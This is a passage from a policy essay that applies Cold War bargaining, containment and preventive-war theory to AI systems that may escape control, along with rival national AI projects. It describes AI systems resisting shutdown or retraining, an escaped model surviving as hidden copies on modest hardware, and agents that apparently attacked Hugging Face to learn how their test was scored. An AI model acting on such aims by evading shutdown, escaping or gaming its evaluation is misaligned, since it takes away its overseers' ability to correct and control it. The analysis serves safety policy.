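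The example also suggests giving the system more to lose. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, made the best-known case for this in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024). They propose that capable AI systems should be able to own property, make contracts and sue for damages, as corporations already can. They argue that this would make humans safer, and they do not assume that AI systems have feelings.

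Salib and Goldstein start from a future in which some AI systems can make long-term plans and have goals that people do not share. People would want to switch such a system off or retrain it, and the system would want to prevent that. Each side would be safest if it disabled the other first, although both would be better off if neither did. Salib and Goldstein think many small trades could solve this problem, whereas a single promise of peace would fail because neither side could trust the other to keep it. If a system earned income from its work year after year and could spend it on its own goals, it would lose that income in a conflict, and people would lose its work. They compare this to the way trade can discourage war between countries.

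A contract with an AI system to do a particular job for a particular payment is détente applied to an AI system, but with less reliance on a treaty. Such a contract is also easy to check, unlike the nearest human precedent, the Basic Principles of 1972, which failed partly because they were vague.

There are several serious objections.

- A system with property can buy computing power or influence. If it is patient, it could trade peacefully until it was strong enough to stop.
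- The gains from trade may be too small. An AI that was better than people at everything could still benefit from trading with them, because its own time would be limited. But economists' usual argument here shows that trade is better than no trade, and a very powerful system could also take people's land and energy without paying.
- The system has little reason to trust an offer. Its developer can alter it or run it in a simulated world, and a later legislature could cancel its rights.
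- It is unclear who would be bound. If one copy of a model signs a contract, people could not assume that thousands of other copies or the next version will honour it.

Salib and Goldstein could answer the worry about trust by pointing out that companies and foreign investors face it too, and that courts gradually earn trust by enforcing contracts for years. AI may develop too quickly for that. The objection about power is harder to answer. Trade protects people best while they are strong enough to make it hard to take what they have by force, so it probably has to be combined with good defences.

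The right response also depends on what the AI system wants. METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that the main motive of the agents that attacked Hugging Face seemed to be learning how their test was scored. An agent with a goal like that may have no use for future wages or property, and the right response is better training and supervision. Bargaining is more relevant to systems with lasting goals, and it is most promising before they escape. Paying a system that had already escaped would look more like paying a ransom, and might teach other systems that they can gain by escaping.

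### Containment and shutdown

Kennan expected Soviet power to weaken if the West held firm and waited. A trained model on a disk does not weaken through exhaustion, loss of faith in an ideology or a succession crisis, but it does become outdated. If it can't improve itself while cut off, a model frozen in 2026 would face better-defended computers in 2028, with stronger AI systems helping to protect them. So time may favour the people containing it, but only while they keep it away from the hardware it would need to run and improve.

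How long they can keep this up depends on how much the containment harms them. Gruetzemacher sorts emergency measures into three classes. The mildest affect at most one data centre, the second restrict networks and computing more widely, and the third shut down essential infrastructure such as power. He warns that the third could harm billions of people by disrupting medical care, food and water. Containing the Soviet Union cost the United States a modest share of its income for forty years, but a country without electricity would be in desperate trouble within days, so in the worst cases waiting would hurt the containing side first.

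Accidental losses of control are easier to handle, because no system is resisting and disconnecting the AI agents involved from each other should stop the trouble. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the rules that halt stock trading in a crash, and thinks governments could introduce them now without much political difficulty. He would reserve the drastic measures for an adversarial system, and require approval from higher officials at each step.

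Shutting down an adversarial AI system is final only if no usable copy survives. A government that has lost a uranium plant needs years to build another, but a copied model can be running again as soon as someone, or some program, loads it onto suitable chips. If responders had a 99 per cent chance of finding each copy, they would find every copy about 90 per cent of the time if there were ten, but only about 37 per cent of the time if there were a hundred.

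The need for chips makes this less alarming. A large model cannot run usefully on an ordinary laptop, and one copy on a few chips can do much less than thousands of copies in a data centre. But a single copy needs fairly little hardware. MIRI's draft treaty would leave groups of up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, and 16 of them have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. Controls meant to prevent large training runs would therefore not necessarily stop someone from running a finished model.

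The one nearly certain remedy Gruetzemacher identifies is to leave the restrictions in place indefinitely or replace all the affected computers and networks. He doubts anyone would pay for this unless the damage had already been close to existential. Otherwise, officials would have to decide when to reconnect without knowing for sure that the system was gone, while under great pressure to do it early.

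An escaped system could also be running in several countries at once. Responders would then need those countries' help or have to act on their territory without it, which Gruetzemacher acknowledges would violate their sovereignty. A host government would have much less reason to protect a system that nobody controls than one of its own companies. But before cooperating, it would have to be convinced, perhaps within hours, that the foreigners asking it to shut down its data centres were telling the truth about their reasons.

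## When force would do better than restriction

If a foreign government refuses to shut down a dangerous AI project on its territory, other governments can go on restricting the project or they can use force. The case for dismantling it by sabotage, seizure or bombing depends on roughly six premises:

1. The developer is hostile, and nobody can bargain with it.
2. Time favours the developer, so waiting makes it more dangerous.
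3. An attack can destroy its capability, and it cannot soon rebuild.
4. No protector will intervene, and escalation will not leave the attacker worse off.
5. The attacker knows enough about the project, early enough to act.
6. Whatever follows the attack will be less dangerous than what it replaced.

A government does not have to be certain of all six. If it is very sure that disaster is close, it might accept a poor chance of destroying the project. But if any of the six is clearly false, bargaining or restriction is usually better.

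### Who decides that a developer is hostile

American officials considered the Soviet government hostile throughout the Cold War, yet it signed limits on missile launchers in 1972 and mostly kept to them. A hostile government can therefore keep a bargain, at least where the other side can check compliance.

An AI developer can also be dangerous without being hostile. A laboratory that loses control of its system may mean no harm, and help might then work better than force. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that no state wants its rivals to lose control of a superintelligence. They note that the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The assumption of hostility fits an AI system already working against people better than it fits most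 companies.

Supporters of force can reply that motives don't matter, because a careless developer that ignores every warning is as dangerous as a malicious one. This argument is fair, but a government that relies on it should have to show that the developer ignored warnings.

In practice, a president or prime minister would decide who counts as hostile, on the advice of intelligence agencies that depend on AI companies for much of their technical knowledge. Those companies have an interest in the decision. Rendall and colleagues write that much of the lobbying behind the idea of an AI race with China comes from the technology industry. They compare it to earlier cases of groups exaggerating foreign threats when they had inside information and something to gain. They also quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence is "almost entirely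 constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". The evidence for this is stronger on what Americans have said than on what China plans, because public statements would not reveal a secret Chinese project.

Guatemala in 1954 shows how such a judgement can go wrong. The United Fruit Company had lobbied Washington against President Arbenz, although historians disagree about how much this mattered compared with a sincere fear of communism. After the coup, CIA officers searched the fallen government's papers for proof that Moscow had controlled it and found very little.

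Overthrow also worked best against the least hostile governments. In O'Rourke's count, American allies fell far more often than Soviet allies. A government that wants to act against dangerous AI might similarly target a small foreign company with no strong protector because it is within reach, even if the most dangerous project is elsewhere.

Officials could also use the label against domestic companies they dislike. Anthropic only lost customers in its dispute with the Pentagon, but officials with the power to dismantle developers could target a president's critics or a friendly company's competitors. Labeling a developer hostile can also make it look hostile, because a developer that expects an attack will hide its work and stop answering questions.

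A government could reduce these dangers by announcing in advance what conduct would justify force, such as refusing inspections or exceeding an agreed limit on training. People with no financial stake in AI could check the evidence. The government could also ask whether it would close one of its own laboratories on the same evidence. If it would not, its real reason for attacking is probably rivalry. These checks take time, so in an emergency officials might need the power to order a short, reversible disruption before the review is complete.

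### How a shift in power can cause war

Kennan thought time favoured the West, but a restricted AI developer can become more dangerous even while it falls behind. The main theory of preventive war deals only with relative power, and it explains why two governments might fight even if neither hates the other.

War destroys things that both sides value, so some settlement would normally leave both better off than fighting. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) identifies a commitment problem as one reason states sometimes fail to reach one. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nobody can enforce the promise once it is strong. Knowing this, its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

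In this account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than because it expects to be attacked. German leaders in 1914, for example, worried that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans and undermine their ally, Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wished to promise restraint, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been so obviously unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. He claims only that this made German leaders more willing to risk war, not that it caused the war on its own.

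Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out how large the shift in power has to be. In his model, states 1 and 2 divide a fixed amount of benefits in every period, and state 1 is getting stronger. Bargaining breaks down if

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

- *t* is the current period, and *t*+1 is the next one.
- M₁(t) and M₂(t) are the total benefits, now and in future, that each state can guarantee itself by fighting in period *t*.
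- δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the value of a benefit next period relative to the same benefit now. Patient states have a δ close to 1.
- B is the value of everything there is to divide, now and in future. If each period's benefits are worth 1, then B = 1/(1 − δ).

The left side measures how much power state 1 gains from one period to the next. The right side is what the two states together would save by not fighting. So the states go to war if the gain in one period is bigger than the savings.

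The inequality follows from the limit on what state 1 can credibly offer. It can hand over all of this period's benefits, which are worth 1. From the next period on, it will accept no less than M₁(t+1), because it could get that much by fighting. Its offer is therefore worth at most 1 + δ[B − M₁(t+1)] to state 2. State 2 fights if it can get more than this by fighting now. Rearranging gives Powell's condition.

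If both states are very patient and state 1's chance of winning rises only once, the condition becomes Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*, where Δ is the rise and *d* is the share of the benefits that war would destroy. If war would destroy 20 per cent, the chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points, and if it would destroy half, no rise is large enough. A nuclear war could easily destroy more than half of what either side values, so by this condition neither the United States nor China should start one to stop the other from pulling ahead.

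This reassuring result assumes that war would be as damaging after the shift as before it. The weaker state is then safe from the worst demands, because the stronger one still wants to avoid fighting. A decisive strategic advantage might remove that protection. If state 1 will later be certain of winning without losses, it will have no reason to leave state 2 anything. A patient state 2 then does better by fighting now, as long as it has some chance of winning and the war would leave something to win. So whether attacking an AI project makes sense under the theory depends heavily on whether superintelligence would let its owner win a war with few losses.

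Fearon doubts that force would do better than restriction. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to undo nuclear deterrence. To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at nearly the same time, using a plan it could never test. The target could respond with decoys, or by smuggling weapons into the attacker's cities. North Korea's population is 7 per cent of America's and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. Fearon concludes that the fear of a rival getting AGI first does not justify attacking it.

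This is a good answer to the fear of conquest. It does not address the fear of losing control of AI, since Fearon says he has no considered view on AI systems that act on their own. But the commitment problem is also weaker when the fear is losing control. If both governments believe an uncontrolled superintelligence would ruin them both, neither gains much by breaking a promise not to build one.

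The theory suggests some ways to avoid war. Fearon notes that a rising state may limit its new strength, or give some of it away, so that its rival has less reason to attack. A leader in AI could cap its data centres or share access to its models while its rival still has the power to object. Patell and Guest add that a promise of restraint may not need to last forever, because a rival that expects to catch up only has to feel safe until then.

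It is also unclear how often the condition holds. In a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell concedes that the condition seems to require a very large shift in power, and that a state can partly offset such a shift by spending more on its own forces. Some states might not see the shift as a threat. Karl Mueller, who co-wrote the rideout strategy, suggests in his chapter of Kreps and colleagues that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first and then use the technology more effectively than they do.

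Powell also describes a second cause of war, which doesn't require a shift in power. A state may be able to deter its rival indefinitely but have to spend so much each year that fighting a single war looks preferable. His example is Eisenhower's 1953 letter to Dulles about preventive war. This gives little support for attacking AI projects at present, because the lost sales and diplomatic effort that chip controls impose on the United States are a far smaller burden than a war would be.

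### How long the destruction would last

In these models, fighting settles the dispute permanently. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the models do not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem unless one state completely destroys the other. Their objection applies strongly to disarming strikes, because a government that survives the bombing of its data centres can rebuild them, and the attacker will face the same choice in a few years.

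Iraq restarted its nuclear program after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, and an AI developer that kept its staff and copies of its models could probably do the same. In the delay model, an attack in the last year before superintelligence gains at most three years of delay.

A three-year delay might still be worth a lot. If the attacker expected to have reliable safety methods or a working treaty by then, it would not need to stop the rival permanently, but it would need a plan for using the time. It could also attack again, as Israel and the United States did in Iran, but that would commit it to a series of wars, and the target would prepare better for each one.

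### Escalation, and what an attacker would know

Hungary and North Korea had protectors, but the United States and China, where the leading AI developers are, don't need them because they have nuclear weapons. Fearon compares war between non-nuclear states to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which the two sides bid by accepting a higher risk of disaster. A government that regarded its AI project as vital to its survival might accept a very high risk.

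The target could also retaliate against the attacker's AI industry. Mueller warns that a threat to respond in kind may not deter a state that is losing the race, because it might gladly sacrifice its own weaker AI sector to cripple the leader's. If the United States attacked after a Chinese breakthrough, it would probably still have more data centres to lose than China.

Supporters of force can answer that a small covert attack need not start a war. Mueller agrees that some attacks would be too limited to bring a nuclear response, but he thinks neither side could be sure in advance where the limit was. A covert attack is also harder to deter because the attacker may expect to escape blame, though the attack may do too little damage to be worth the risk.

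An attacker would also need good information. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons programmes that no longer existed. AI projects are harder to judge than nuclear ones, because the same data centre can serve hospitals, banks and an air force. Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that tests of models' abilities are often imprecise.

Some political scientists think hidden programmes are the most likely to cause preventive wars. Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* introduces the work of Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who argue that the large, fast shifts in power that can lead to preventive war usually come from military investments such as nuclear programmes. A state has a reason not to start such a programme if it knows its rival can see it and would attack. War becomes more likely when the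 rival has to guess what the state is doing. Outsiders can see much of an AI project's hardware but hardly any of its algorithmic progress, so a government could easily guess wrong.

Good spying might settle some of this, but the clearest evidence would probably come late, when an attack gains the least time.

### What would come next

The 1953 coup in Iran installed a friendly government but eventually led to a much more hostile one. After an attack on an AI developer, the work would probably continue under military control or at other companies. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 AGI research projects in 37 countries, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of these projects were far from the frontier, but removing the leading developer could give a less careful one time to catch up.

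The most hopeful argument for force is that a frightening crisis can make rivals more willing to bargain. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to the hotline and the partial test ban less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis. A limited attack that did not lead to war might similarly convince both governments that they needed an agreement. Relying on this is risky, partly because Kennedy and Khrushchev reached those agreements after avoiding a direct attack on each other.

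### An illustrative comparison

A calculation shows how these considerations can trade off. All the numbers are invented. Suppose a contained rival has a 10 per cent chance each year of crossing a danger line, such as building a system that nobody can control. The chance that it crosses within ten years is

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65 per cent.

Now suppose an attack has a 60 per cent chance of halting the project for three years and otherwise achieves nothing. If *r* is the yearly chance of crossing whenever the project is running after the attack, the ten-year chance is

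1 − [0.6 × (1 − r)^7 + 0.4 × (1 − r)^10].

The first term in the brackets covers a successful attack, which leaves seven dangerous years out of ten. The second covers a failed attack, which leaves all ten.

| Yearly chance after the attack | Chance of crossing within ten years |
|---|---|
| 5% (the attack discourages the rival) | 34% |
| 10% (no change) | 57% |
| 12.2% (break-even) | 65%, the same as containment |
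| 15% (the attack provokes a race) | 73% |

The attack therefore helps only if it raises the later yearly chance by less than about 2.2 percentage points. That margin is small, given that Iraq greatly expanded its secret nuclear work after the Osirak raid. But an attack that frightened the rival into slowing down would help a lot.

The benefit of an attack also depends on the period considered. If only the next five years count, perhaps because the attacker expects to have a solution by then, an attack that does not change the yearly chance reduces the danger from 41 per cent to 28. Over twenty years, it reduces the danger only from 88 per cent to 85.

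Ending the project permanently would be much better than halting it for three years. If the attack had a 60 per cent chance of ending the project for good, the ten-year danger would fall to 26 per cent, or to 32 per cent if failed attacks raised the yearly danger to 15 per cent. This is the best argument for full rollback over a disarming strike. However, only 3 of the 23 covert rollback attempts in O'Rourke's count succeeded. At that rate, the ten-year danger would be 57 per cent if failure did not raise the yearly danger, and 70 per cent if failure raised it to 15 per cent. Even these figures generously assume that a new government would abandon the project.

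These figures leave out the risk of escalation. Let *e* be the extra chance that the attack starts a major war, and let W be how bad that war would be compared with the rival crossing the line. The attack reduces total expected harm only if *e* × W is smaller than the fall in the ten-year chance of crossing, which is about 7.8 percentage points with no provocation. If the war would be as bad as crossing the line, the attack is worthwhile only if the extra chance of war is below 7.8 percentage points. If the attack also raises the yearly chance of crossing to just 11 per cent, that limit drops to about 4 points.

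### When every side may lose control

The calculation so far includes only the rival's project. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race carries three risks: a country might lose the race, the race might lead to war, or people could lose control of AI altogether, whichever side is ahead. Racing leaves less time for safety research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety. It also gives careful developers a reason to cut corners, and the least careful developer may decide the outcome for everybody.

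An attack that slows the rival may also affect the attacker's own developers, which changes the comparison. Suppose, again for illustration, that the attacker's developers have a separate 4 per cent yearly chance of losing control. Under containment, the chance that at least one side loses control within ten years is then about 77 per cent. An attack that changes neither side's yearly chance reduces this to 72 per cent. If the attacker speeds up its own work to prepare for retaliation, and its yearly chance rises to 8 per cent, the combined chance is 81 per cent. The attack lowers the combined chance only if the attacker's yearly chance stays below about 5.9 per cent.

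The attacker could instead use a longer lead to slow down. If it halved its own yearly chance to 2 per cent, the total would fall to about 65 per cent. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a related argument for staying well ahead in 2024, saying that a leader could use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the United States would do so, because the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether a superintelligence would have the right goals. A leader could also slow down without attacking anyone, so this benefit comes only partly from the attack.

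### Which numbers history can supply

The Cold War and later strikes on weapons programmes give rough evidence for some of these inputs. They show how often attempts to remove a government failed, how long some states took to rebuild their programmes, and that an attack can make a government try harder to get the weapons. They are less useful for estimating the chance of escalation, because no state has bombed a nuclear power's main weapons facilities to stop a programme.

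The yearly chance of crossing the line cannot be estimated from history, because nobody has yet built a superintelligence and there is no record of how often such projects go wrong. Expert surveys are a poor substitute. In one from 2023, according to Rendall and colleagues, 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043, so most thought it less likely than that. The benefit of an attack also depends on this yearly chance. If it were 2 per cent under containment, the same attack would reduce the ten-year danger from 18 per cent to 15, and a 3 per cent chance of an equally terrible war would cancel nearly all of the gain.
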